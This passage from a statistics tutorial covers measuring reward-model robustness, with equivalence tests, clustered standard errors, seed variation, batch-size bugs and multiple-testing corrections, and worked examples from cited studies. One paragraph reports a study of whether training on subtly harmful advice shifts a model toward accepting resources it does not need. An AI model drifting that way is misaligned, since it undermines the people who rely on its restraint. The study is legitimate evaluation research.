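This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the drop lies entirely between minus and plus the tolerance. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests uses a 5% significance level, which excludes 5% at each end.

Here are four possible results on 400 items, including those of Models A and B:

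| Losses and gains | Drop | 90% interval | Within 2 points? | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0 | −1.8 to 1.8 | yes | yes |
| 30 and 30 | 0 | −3.2 to 3.2 | no | yes |
| 16 and 4 (Model A) | 3 | 1.2 to 4.8 | no | yes |
| 36 and 24 (Model B) | 3 | −0.2 to 6.2 | no | no |

The first two models have the same accuracy before and after the perturbation, but only the first passes with a tolerance of 2 points. The second has three times as many flips, so its true drop could plausibly be 3 points.

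Model A's drop is significantly different from zero but within the tolerance of 5 points, so the perturbation probably does some harm, but less than the researcher had decided to care about. This combination becomes common with large test sets. Model B's result is inconclusive on both counts. Its drop might be zero or it might be 6 points, and 400 items were not enough to tell.

If no items flip, the simple interval has zero width and would satisfy any tolerance, so the researcher should use Tango's interval instead. For 400 items with no flips, Tango's 90% interval extends about 0.7 points either way.

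A non-inferiority test uses only the first of the two one-sided tests. It checks whether the drop is smaller than the tolerance and sets no limit on a rise. It can therefore support the claim that a perturbation does no harm, but not that it makes no difference. When Wu and colleagues added strings such as "and true is true", the accuracy of QRM-Llama3.1-8B rose by 12.9 points, which would easily pass a non-inferiority test and fail an equivalence test.

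Showing equivalence within a given margin takes at least as many items as detecting a drop of that size. At a 10% flip rate, a test needs about 2,140 items to have 80% power to show equivalence within 2 points if the true drop is zero. If the true drop is 1 point, it needs about 6,200, because the true drop is only 1 point below the limit. A non-inferiority test needs about 1,550 items if the true drop is zero.

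### Stating a bound and testing a difference of zero

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, September 2026) tested whether methods for running a language model more efficiently made its answers worse. A second model rated the answers from 1 to 7, and Kaplan set the tolerance at 0.3 rating points before collecting the data. Storing the model's weights at 4-bit instead of 16-bit precision passed the equivalence test over 220 prompts, but 3-bit precision did not.

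The October follow-up, Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), handled tolerances differently. Kaplan examined whether further training had changed a model's behaviour, for example its willingness to turn down resources that a task did not require. Kaplan trained two models on medical advice, varied the share of the advice that was subtly harmful, and measured the change in the share of acceptable answers.

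For each comparison without a detectable change, the October study reports an equivalence bound, which is the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. For the four examples on 400 items, the bounds would be 1.8, 3.2, 4.8 and 6.2 points. Readers can compare the bound with whatever tolerance they need. The study also uses 5 points as a reference, the threshold for "no effect" during planning. But Kaplan states that the 5 points were not fixed as a bound before the measurements, so comparisons with them are less strict than the equivalence tests in the September study. This doesn't affect the bounds themselves, because calculating them involves no tolerance.

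A claim of equivalence can hold only for the setting in which it was tested. With three quarters of its training advice harmful, one model stayed within 3 points of a version trained only on correct advice when step-by-step reasoning was switched on. With reasoning switched off, the same model gave acceptable answers 30 points less often. Kaplan's bound was valid only for the setting in which it was measured. Similarly, if a reward model stays within 2 points when spaces are added, that result does not limit how far its accuracy might drop under other perturbations.

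Both studies also include a null test, a comparison where the true difference must be zero. In the October study, every version of a model answered every question twice, and Kaplan compared the two sets of answers. If the method works, about 5% of the 95% intervals should exclude zero by chance. On the questions about resources, 2 of 40 did, and on two other sets of questions, 1 of 40 and 0 of 40 did. This directly checks the standard errors, because intervals that were too narrow would have excluded zero more often.

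A null test can also catch software bugs. The September study included a text generation method that should, in theory, produce exactly the same distribution of answers as the ordinary method. During development, differences between the methods exposed two programming errors that would otherwise have looked like real effects on quality.

A null test scores the original items a second time, on the setup used for the perturbed ones. A reward model with fixed scores should produce no flips, but the test is still worth running because scores can depend slightly on the hardware and on how many items the computer processes at once. Kaplan found that one unmodified model, set to always pick its most probable next word, produced different text on two machines after a few hundred tokens because the machines rounded their sums differently. If 1% of the items flip without any perturbation, a 2% flip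 rate with one is weaker evidence of an effect than it seems.

### Choosing a tolerance

The tolerance depends on how large a drop would matter in practice, so it can't be calculated from a formula. Some ways of choosing it are still better than others.

Lin used a tolerance of 5 points, the top of the range of gains that the field claims. All the frame-selection methods in the full comparison tested as equivalent to evenly spaced frames within 5 points, but none did within 3. This rules out a gain as large as the best in the literature, but not a typical gain of 2 or 3 points. Lin states this limit and calls the tolerance a choice. Reporting only the 5-point result would suggest "no difference" much more strongly than the data support.

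In the September study, Kaplan gave two reasons for the tolerance of 0.3 rating points. It was smaller than any effect the judge had flagged as noticeable in pilot runs, and it was about equal to the precision of those runs. The first is a good reason. The second is risky as a general rule, because a noisier pilot would justify a looser tolerance, and robustness would then be easiest to claim for the least precise studies.

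The error rate is a sensible starting point for deciding how large a drop in a reward model's accuracy to tolerate. A drop from 90% to 88% raises the error rate from 10% to 12%, an increase of one fifth. A drop from 97% to 95% is also 2 points, but it raises the error rate from 3% to 5%, an increase of two thirds. A tolerance of 2 points may therefore be reasonable for the first model but too generous for the second.

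The right tolerance also depends on the purpose of the test. If the accuracies will be used to rank models, the tolerance should be smaller than the gaps between them. In reWordBench, five of the ten models have an accuracy of 92% on the full set of original items, rounded to the nearest point, so they differ by less than a point. At a 5% flip rate, showing equivalence within half a point would take about 17,000 items, so a benchmark of a few thousand is too small. If the reward model will be used to train a chatbot, the tolerance should depend on how much a given drop in accuracy worsens the chatbot. There is no established way to calculate this, so any tolerance is partly a guess.

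Label errors set a practical lower limit on the drop a test set can detect or rule out. If a perturbation makes 1% of the labels wrong, a perfectly robust model with 90% accuracy will appear to drop by 0.8 points. That is most of a 1-point tolerance, so a tolerance that small makes sense only if people have checked the perturbed labels carefully.

Setting a tolerance for the accuracy drop does not limit how many preferences flip. A researcher who wants to claim that preferences are stable should also set a maximum flip rate and check that the upper end of the Wilson interval falls below it. If 20 of 400 items flip, the observed rate is 5% and the upper end is 7.6%, so the data support a claim that fewer than 8% of preferences change, but not that fewer than 6% do.

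## Related items, random perturbations and repeated runs

The tests and standard errors up to this point assume that the items are independent, but in reward benchmarks they often aren't. RewardBench's 984 code items come from 164 programming problems, each in six programming languages. RM-Bench makes nine comparisons for every prompt. A researcher who tests ten paraphrases of each of 400 items gets 4,000 results from only 400 items.

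If a perturbation makes a reward model misjudge the Python version of a problem, it may well make the model misjudge the Java version too. The second mistake is then weaker evidence than a mistake on an unrelated problem, and a standard error calculated as if every row were independent will be too small.

### How many items a cluster is worth

A group of items that share a source is a cluster. The cost of clustering is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. It is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if the same number of items were independent. For clusters of $m$ items each,

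$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\,r$$

Here $r$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between clusters. For a drop in accuracy, the analyst calculates $r$ from the item-level differences (1 for a loss, −1 for a gain, 0 for no change), so it measures how strongly items in the same cluster change together. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) calculates it this way for its own paired comparisons.

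Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective number of items. For the 984 code items, with six versions of each problem:

| Correlation | Design effect | Effective items | Minimum detectable drop if 10% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 984 | 2.8 points |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 656 | 3.5 points |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 281 | 5.3 points |
| 1 | 6 | 164 | 6.9 points |

If the correlation in the code items is 0.5 and all the other items are independent, the full benchmark of 2,985 items measures accuracy about as precisely as 1,640 independent items would.

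Adding more versions of the same problems soon stops helping. A cluster is never worth more than $1/r$ independent items, so with a correlation $r$ of 0.5, translating the problems into a hundred languages would make each worth at most two independent problems. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found a similar effect when language models rated the same item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

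Published correlations vary widely. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation within rules is about 0.9, so its thousands of questions provide only as much information as about 130 independent ones. By contrast, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that clustering by prompt made practically no difference in the Arena preference data, where people rarely submit the same prompt twice. The closest parallel to RewardBench's code items is probably MGSM, which consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Miller found that accounting for clustering made the standard error of one model's accuracy on MGSM 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28.

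These figures are not for drops, which may have a different correlation. If a problem is too hard for the model in all six languages, the model gets all six versions wrong both before and after the perturbation, so all six differences are zero. Pairing removes this shared difficulty and leaves any shared sensitivity to the perturbation.

### Clustered standard errors

The analyst doesn't need to know $r$ to calculate a standard error that allows for clusters. Let $D_{ic}$ be the difference for item $i$ in cluster $c$, and $\bar D$ the drop. Miller's formula for paired, clustered data is equivalent to

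$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (D_{ic} - \bar D)\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum adds the deviations within one cluster, and the total is then squared. If items in a cluster change in the same direction, their deviations add up to a large total. If every cluster contains one item, the result is the ordinary paired standard error.

Suppose a perturbation of the 984 code items causes 60 losses and 30 gains, a drop of 3.0 points. The ordinary paired standard error is 0.96 points, and the interval runs from 1.2 to 4.9. The clustered result depends on how the flips are distributed among the problems:

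| Where the 90 flips occur | Clustered standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90 problems, one language each | 0.93 points | 1.2 to 4.9 |
| 30 problems, three languages each | 1.65 points | −0.2 to 6.3 |
| 15 problems, all six languages | 2.35 points | −1.6 to 7.7 |

(In the last two rows, all the flips in a problem go the same way.)

McNemar's test has the same weakness. On the 90 flips, the exact version gives a p-value of 0.002. But if the flips occurred in 15 whole problems, with 10 lost and 5 gained, testing the problems instead of the flips gives a p-value of 0.30.

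A sign-flip permutation test can allow for this by reversing the signs of all the differences in a cluster together. *MuSeToM* (2026), which compares language models with people on questions about short stories, similarly swaps human and model results for a whole story at a time. The six-item rule then applies to clusters. If fewer than six problems changed, the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.05, even if each problem changed in all six languages.

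For a bootstrap, the analyst draws whole prompts or problems with replacement and keeps all the data for each one, including the results before and after the perturbation. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared resampling individual pairs with resampling whole contexts, using 1,200 pairs, six from each of 200 contexts. Resampling whole contexts made the intervals 11% to 27% wider, but the ranking of the models was the same in all 10,000 resamples.

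RM-Bench makes nine comparisons per prompt from only six scores, and each response takes part in three comparisons. *AdaJudge* (2026) reports about 1,330 prompts, which makes about 12,000 comparisons. The easiest way to handle the overlap is to average the results for each prompt and treat the prompt as a single item. The same method works for several perturbations of one item. With 400 items and ten perturbations of each, the researcher averages each item's ten differences and calculates the standard error from the 400 averages, not from the 4,000 rows.

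### Planning by the number of sources

Clustered methods have trouble when there are few clusters, because a handful of clusters gives a poor idea of how much clusters vary. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how serious this is. GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems, contains many variants of each template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from it, spread over different numbers of templates, and recorded how much one model's accuracy varied between draws:

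| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of accuracy | Coverage of ordinary 95% interval | Coverage of cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

All four designs have 100 problems, and the ordinary interval was about equally wide in each. With ten templates, it contained the true value only half the time. The cluster bootstrap interval contained it much more often but was still too narrow. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, the cluster bootstrap's coverage fell to 53% with two repositories and to zero with one.

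Qiu corrects for this by estimating the correlation from data outside the evaluation. A pilot on 15 other questions gave a correlation of 0.74, and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect raised its coverage to at least 93%. For a typical new system on SWE-bench, the public results of ten earlier systems predicted the effect of concentrating the tasks with an error of at most 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. Predictions from three earlier systems were nearly as accurate.

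The textbook design effect was less accurate at predicting how much the standard deviation would grow. It predicted a 2.77-fold increase when the number of templates fell from 100 to ten, but the measured increase was 3.52-fold. The prediction was too low because each draw of 100 templates used a large share of the limited supply, so the draws overlapped and their accuracies varied less. Once Qiu allowed for this, the prediction was 3.49. This correction is for claims about a fixed pool of problems, while claims about problems outside the pool need the ordinary formula, which Qiu also uses to widen the intervals.

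Adding variants helps much less than adding templates. At a correlation of 0.74, going from five to ten variants per template doubles the number of problems but reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

Qiu also made a mistake that is easy to repeat with perturbed benchmarks. The first analysis put different templates in the pilot and the main test, but 28 to 37 of the original questions had templates in both. Splitting by original question barely changed the results for single answers, but it made a correction for success in at least one of 16 attempts look worse. A pilot for RewardBench's code items should likewise keep all versions of a problem together, rather than use the Python versions to plan a test on the Java versions.

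It isn't always obvious what should count as a cluster. Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of the MMLU-Pro exam as clusters when comparing neighbouring models on its leaderboard. The correlations within subjects were mostly tiny, but a subject has about 860 questions on average, so even a correlation of 0.036 gives a design effect of about 32. The number of comparisons that the exam was too small to settle rose from four to six out of nine. This calculation is right if the claim extends to new subjects, but too pessimistic if any future version of the exam would cover the same 14 subjects in the same proportions. In another set of mathematics problems, grouping by subject and difficulty seemed to show strong clustering, but Qiu found that the extra variation disappeared when every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulties. By the same logic, a reward benchmark's chat and safety sections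 are usually not clusters, but each of its programming problems is.

Qiu's correlations are for a model's accuracy, and they differed between systems. A researcher planning to measure a drop in accuracy should run the pilot with and without the perturbation and calculate the correlation from the differences.

### What an error bar can support

The result could also have been different for reasons other than the choice of items. If the perturbation is random, another set of typos might have lowered accuracy more. If the researcher trained the reward model, another training seed (the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples) would have produced a slightly different model. The same model can also give the same text slightly different scores on different computers.

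| What varies | How to measure it | What the error bar supports |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Clustered standard error or bootstrap | A claim about other items of the same kind |
| Random perturbation | Perturb the same items again | A claim about this kind of noise, not just these typos |
| Training seed | Train the model again | A claim about a training method, not just one model |
| Numerical differences | Score the same text again | A claim that others can reproduce the figure |

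Repeating one step measures only the variation from that step. Miller's formula for models that answer each question several times also applies to repeated random perturbations. If each of $n$ independent items goes through $K$ perturbations, the standard error of the average drop is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{draw}}/K}{n}}$$

$V_{\text{item}}$ is the variance between items in their average difference, and $V_{\text{draw}}$ is the typical variance between perturbations of one item. Using more perturbations per item shrinks only the second term.

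For example, suppose that 24 of 400 items are fragile. Random typos make the model go from right to wrong on each of these half the time, and never affect its results on the other 376. The drop averages 3 points, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points between sets of typos. After ten sets, the average drop on these 400 items has a standard error of 0.2 points. But another 400 items might contain 15 fragile ones, or 35. As an estimate of the drop across the whole population of items, the same average has a standard error of 0.62 points, which more sets of typos could reduce only to 0.59.

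### Three languages and ten random draws

An early study of reward models shows how easy it is to misread an error bar. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested one reward model from the OpenAssistant project on pairs of summaries. The prompt is a text and the two responses summarize it. They used translation software to put the prompts, the responses or both into French, German and Spanish. Accuracy in English was 72.3%. After translation it was, in percent:

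| Translated part | French | German | Spanish | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 70.30 | 70.18 | 70.38 | 70.29 ± 0.08 |
| Responses | 65.52 | 65.17 | 66.39 | 65.69 ± 0.52 |
| Both | 64.46 | 63.54 | 65.32 | 64.44 ± 0.73 |

With translated prompts, accuracy drops by 2.0 points. The 0.08 is the standard deviation of the three accuracies in the first row, and it shows that French, German and Spanish prompts lowered accuracy by almost the same amount on these items. It does not measure how much the drop would vary with other items, so dividing 2.0 by 0.08 does not show that the drop is 25 standard errors from zero.

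The agreement between languages is weaker evidence than it looks. All three drops are measured from the same 72.3%, so if the model scored too high on the English items by chance, all three drops are too large. The three translated sets also contain the same summaries, which creates the same problem as the 4,000 rows, here with three rows per item.

LeVine and colleagues call the accuracies "significantly lower" but report no test of the drop. They also don't give the number of items or flips, so readers can't calculate the paired standard error. For a 2-point drop to be significant, it would take about 960 independent items at a 10% flip rate and about 5,500 at 57%, the highest rate that the two accuracies allow. The drop may well be real, but the ± 0.08 doesn't help readers judge whether it is.

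The spread between languages could also be used to estimate how translation into other languages affects this model on these items. If the three languages were a random sample, the 95% interval for the average drop would be about 1.8 to 2.3 points. But all three are major European languages, so the result may not extend to Thai or Swahili.

In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, raising the probability in steps. They repeated each step with ten different random draws and plotted the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between draws as the error bar. These bars show how much the result depends on which words were changed. Dividing them by $\sqrt{10}$ would give the standard error of the average over draws, but only for the same items. The researchers also warn that heavy word noise may make the labels wrong. More repetitions would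 not reveal this error. Because both experiments used a single reward model, neither kind of error bar supports a claim about reward models in general.

### Training the model again

Variation between training seeds matters when the claim is that a training method makes reward models more or less robust, but not when the claim is only about the one published model being tested.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026; not the Wu of *reWordBench*) studied "choice blindness" in people who compare chatbot responses. When the experimenter secretly presented the rejected response as the participant's own choice, participants failed to notice 91% of the time. To see how such errors could affect a reward model, Wu swapped a share of the training labels and trained a small model, DeBERTa, with five seeds and a larger one, Gemma, with three. The test set of 8,552 pairs stayed the same, and the charts show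 the average over seeds, its standard error and a dot for each seed.

With 10% of the labels swapped, DeBERTa's accuracy was 0.9 points lower on average. Wu then compared each of the five normal models with each of the five corrupted ones. McNemar's test was significant in 16 of the 25 comparisons (64%), though this percentage is rough because the comparisons come from only ten models. About 11% of the preferences differed, so an accuracy difference had to reach roughly 0.7 points to be significant, and some combinations of seeds fell short. A researcher who trained one model of each kind could therefore have found either a significant or a nonsignificant difference on the same test items. With 20% of the labels swapped, the average drop was 2.5 points and all 25 comparisons were significant.

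In other cases the items are the main source of uncertainty. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to explain why a reward model prefers one response to another. To check an explanation, they added the feature it mentioned to a response and noted whether the reward model's score rose. On 300 response pairs, their model's success rate exceeded GPT-4o's by 7.4, 8.9 and 7.7 points for three training seeds. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.8 points, but each seed's 95% interval, from a bootstrap over the response pairs, was about 8 points wide. He and colleagues rightly take the small spread as evidence that the seed hardly matters. But all three results used the same 300 pairs, so they are not independent confirmations of the improvement over GPT-4o.

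A study can also include both kinds of variation in one interval. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained 60 reward models, with three seeds for each combination of methods. They averaged the results within each prompt, then resampled prompts and seeds independently. The design is sound, but three seeds are very few for a bootstrap. On average, resampling three values gives only two thirds of the true variance of their mean, so the interval probably understates the variation from training.

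### When the batch size changes the accuracy

A change in accuracy can also come from the software. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a bug report from a user of the benchmark's code. The user had scored the reward model beaver-7b-v1.0-cost on a set of preference pairs called UltraFeedback. Batch size, the number of texts processed together, should make no difference to accuracy, but accuracy was 0.429 with a batch size of one, 0.476 with two and 0.480 with three. On 985 items, the change from 0.429 to 0.480 was a net gain of about 50 correct items.

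The benchmark's developers found several causes. The software pads shorter texts in a batch to a common length, and some models handled the padding wrongly. Their software also sometimes cut off the end-of-text marker, where a reward model produces its score. One DeBERTa model gave scores from −1.98 to −2.74 to five copies of the same text in one batch. The user had also chosen the wrong chat template, the formatting that separates the prompt from the response. Small rounding differences between batches cause some variation even without a bug.

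After the developers stopped the software from cutting texts and moved the padding to the left, the same model, with the correct template, scored between 45.2% and 46.1% at batch sizes from 1 to 20. Two other models still varied by 1.0 and 1.1 points. The developers advise expecting an error of 1% to 3% in most accuracy results, checking how a downloaded model is set up, and recording the average score gap along with the accuracy. They suspect that models with larger gaps are less sensitive to such noise, which is plausible, but their figures don't show it. The three models had average gaps of −0.16, 0.82 and 2.64, and their accuracies varied by 9, 10 and 11 items. The number of items with a gap close to zero is probably a better guide to a model's sensitivity than the average gap.

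An error of 1 to 3 points is as large as many of the drops in reWordBench, and a larger test set does not remove it if it goes in one direction. The original and perturbed items should therefore go through the same code on the same hardware, preferably one text at a time to avoid padding. Even then, a perturbation that lengthens texts, such as adding quotation marks, can push some of them over the model's length limit, so the software cuts off the end. The resulting drop would be real for that setup, but the length limit would cause it, not the model's reaction to quotation marks. A researcher can count the flips caused by the software alone by running a null test at a different batch size.

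## Many models, many perturbations and comparisons between drops

Most robustness studies report many drops at once. Wu and colleagues tested ten models under 28 transformations, which gives 280 drops, and some would be significant by chance even if no transformation reduced accuracy. Readers also compare drops to decide which model is more robust, and that takes a different calculation from testing each drop against zero.

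### A dialect study of 17 reward models

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested whether reward models are less accurate on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They used GPT-4o to remove every RewardBench item that contained code, because translating a program's keywords can break it, and 1,843 items remained. They then translated each item's prompt and both responses into AAL with two sets of rules.

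Ten rules mostly change the grammar. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" becomes "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The researchers who developed these rules had three AAL speakers judge more than 2,500 sentence pairs, and by majority vote each rule was right at least 91.4% of the time. Ten more rules change the spelling to match pronunciation, so "the" can become "deh". Linguistics students who speak AAL gave social media texts translated this way 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

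Some of the published translations are garbled. "Healthy ways to manage" became "healthy wase to manned", and a correct answer ending in "45 divided by 9 is 5" lost its "is". A dialect classifier gave the translated chosen responses an average AAL probability of 0.10, compared with 0.06 for the originals and 0.39 for AAL texts written by people. Part of any drop may therefore come from odd spelling, and AAL written by people might produce a different drop. Mire and colleagues kept the original labels and say that only a limited check supports this.

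Accuracy fell in all 17 models, by 4 points on average. In one case, a model that had preferred a refusal to reveal the partner's PIN preferred the answer "1234" after translation. Mire and colleagues applied McNemar's test to each model and corrected for the number of models with a procedure by the statistician Sture Holm:

| Drop (points, rounded) | Models | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|
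| 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |

### Why equal drops can have different p-values

Four models have a drop of 2 points in the table, but only the drop of Gemma-2B-rewardmodel-baseline is significant. The paper doesn't report losses and gains, so the reason is a matter of inference. The models probably differ in how many preferences flipped, and rounding hides some of the difference between their drops. On 1,843 items, any net loss from 28 to 46 items rounds to 2 points. These invented counts would all appear as a 2-point drop:

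| Losses | Gains | Exact drop | Flip rate | P-value (uncorrected chi-square) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 27 | 2.0 points | 5% | 0.0001 |
| 96 | 52 | 2.4 points | 8% | 0.0003 |
| 157 | 120 | 2.0 points | 15% | 0.026 |
| 125 | 96 | 1.6 points | 12% | 0.051 |

Because 12 of the 17 results were significant under Holm's procedure, the other five p-values must all have been above 0.01. Some may have been below 0.05, like the 0.026 in the table, so those drops might have been significant if Mire and colleagues had tested only one model.

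The five models without a significant drop have not been shown to be robust. For the model with 157 losses and 120 gains, the 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 3.8 points, and its upper end is close to the average drop of all 17 models. The correction also makes small drops harder to detect. At a 10% flip rate, the strictest threshold for 17 tests raises the minimum detectable drop on 1,843 items from 2.1 to 2.8 points. Showing that a model is robust would require an equivalence test.

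### How false alarms add up

If there is no true drop, a test at the 0.05 level gives a false alarm up to 5% of the time. With 17 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{17}$, or 58%. With 280 tests, the expected number of false alarms is 14.

Tests that share data are not independent. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on the same 400 questions and tested all six pairs. At least one pair differed significantly in 19.2% of 2,000 repetitions, compared with 26.5% for six independent tests. The rate is lower because the comparisons share models, so false alarms tend to occur together. This dependence does not change the expected number of false alarms, but it makes studies with none and studies with several more common.

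### Two corrections, step by step

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result as the threshold for every p-value. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, improved on it by relaxing the threshold after each significant result. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a more lenient procedure with a different aim.

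Suppose a researcher tests one reward model under six perturbations and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest:

| Rank | P-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
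| 6 | 0.400 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, five results are significant. Bonferroni's method leaves one.

Holm's procedure first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6. If that p-value is not above its threshold, the procedure compares the second smallest with 0.05/5, then the third with 0.05/4, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and that result and all later ones are not significant. Here it stops at 0.032, which leaves three significant results.

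The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead starts with the largest p-value and compares it with 0.05. It compares the second largest with 0.05 × 5/6, the third largest with 0.05 × 4/6, and so on, until one is small enough. That result and all those with smaller p-values are significant, even if one of them is above its own threshold. Here 0.400 and 0.046 are too large but 0.032 is below 0.0333, so four results are significant.

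Holm's procedure keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. Suppose that $k$ of the perturbations are truly harmless. When the procedure reaches the first of these, it has tested only harmful ones, so at least $k$ tests remain and the threshold is at most $0.05/k$. The chance that any of the $k$ harmless perturbations has a p-value that small is at most $k \times 0.05/k$, or 5%. This holds however the tests depend on each other, which matters when all the models see the same items. Bonferroni's method has the same guarantee but detects fewer true effects. In Holm's example of ten tests with four very large effects and two moderate ones, the chance of detecting both moderate effects is 44% with Bonferroni's method and 57% with Holm's.

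The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. If a researcher reports 40 significant drops at a rate of 5%, about two of them may be false. Benjamini and Hochberg proved this for independent tests, and according to *Bon-EV*, a paper on multiple testing in genomics, it also holds for positively correlated ones. (Some variants give groups of tests different weights.)

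The choice between Holm's procedure and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can change a study's conclusion. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed 15 outcomes from a trial of two heart attack treatments in 421 patients. The trial's researchers had reported lower mortality with one treatment (p = 0.0095). With 15 tests, that result is significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure but not under Bonferroni's or Holm's. Holm's procedure seems better for a study that names particular models as biased, because even one false claim of bias matters. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure suits a search through many perturbations for ones that deserve a closer look.

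Researchers often publish adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. *Multiple Hypotheses Testing Procedures in Clinical Trials and Genomic Studies* gives the formula for Holm's version, with $J$ tests and $p_{(i)}$ as the $i$th smallest p-value:

$$p^{\text{adj}}_{(j)} = \max_{i \le j}\, \min\{(J - i + 1)\,p_{(i)},\ 1\}$$

For the six perturbations, the adjusted p-values are 0.006, 0.045, 0.048, 0.096, 0.096 and 0.400. The fifth would be 2 × 0.046, or 0.092, but it is raised to 0.096 because an adjusted p-value can't be smaller than the one before it. Chandrahas found such a tie when comparing the published scores of nine language models on the MMLU exam. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, and all three had an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

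Holm's improvement does not extend to confidence intervals. For all 17 intervals in the dialect study to contain the true drops with 95% probability, each has to be a 99.7% interval, which extends about 3 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 2.

### Which tests to correct together

A family is the set of tests that a researcher corrects together. It should include every test that could have led to the claim, whether or not the paper reports it. Chandrahas discusses only the eight gaps between neighbouring models, but corrects for all 36 pairs because the software compared them all. A researcher who tries 20 perturbations and publishes only the worst has a family of 20 tests.

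The family also depends on the question. Mire and colleagues ask which of 17 models lose accuracy on one translated test set, so their family has 17 tests. The family has 280 tests for a claim about which of the 280 drops in reWordBench are real, and 28 for a claim that one particular model is sensitive to some of the transformations. If a researcher decides in advance to test one model only on paraphrases, no correction is necessary. Researchers should choose the family before testing, because choosing it afterwards can make a result look better.

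A larger family of tests requires more flips for significance and more computing. On the exact McNemar test, Holm's strictest threshold raises the minimum net change from six items to 10 for a family of 17 and to 14 for a family of 280. A permutation test with 1,000 random draws can't give a p-value much below 0.001. In a family of 280, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.00018, so with 1,000 draws no drop of any size could be significant.

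### Seventeen models on one set of items

If the translation did no harm and the 17 models were independent, the chance of accuracy falling in all of them would be less than 1 in 100,000. But the models all judged the same translations of the same items, so a rule that garbled a correct answer could have misled most of them. Ten of the models also descend from two language models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and some share training data. Falls in all 17 models are therefore much weaker evidence than falls in 17 separate studies would be.

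An analyst can still test the average drop by averaging the 17 differences for each item and calculating the standard error from the 1,843 averages. Mire and colleagues don't publish the item-level results, but their accuracies are enough to calculate an upper limit. The standard error of the average drop can't be larger than the average of the 17 models' own standard errors, which is 1.6 points if as many preferences flipped as the accuracies allow (about 48% on average). The average drop is 3.9 points, or at least 2.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of items.

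Translation errors could still explain part of the drop. For a model at 78% accuracy, the average before translation, about 7% of the labels would have to become wrong to produce all of it.

### Testing whether two drops differ

Among the models with a 2-point drop, Gemma-2B-rewardmodel-baseline has a significant result and RM-Mistral-7B does not. This does not show that the Gemma model is more sensitive to dialect, because each model's significance test compares its drop with zero, not with the other model's drop. Models A and B, for example, had very different p-values although both lost exactly 3 points.

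To compare two drops, the analyst subtracts one from the other item by item. Let $D_{1i}$ be the first model's difference on item $i$ (1 for a loss, −1 for a gain, 0 for no change) and $D_{2i}$ the second model's. Then

$$E_i = D_{1i} - D_{2i}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i (E_i - \bar E)^2}$$

The average $\bar E$ is the difference between the two drops. The formula is again the paired standard error, applied to drops instead of right-or-wrong results.

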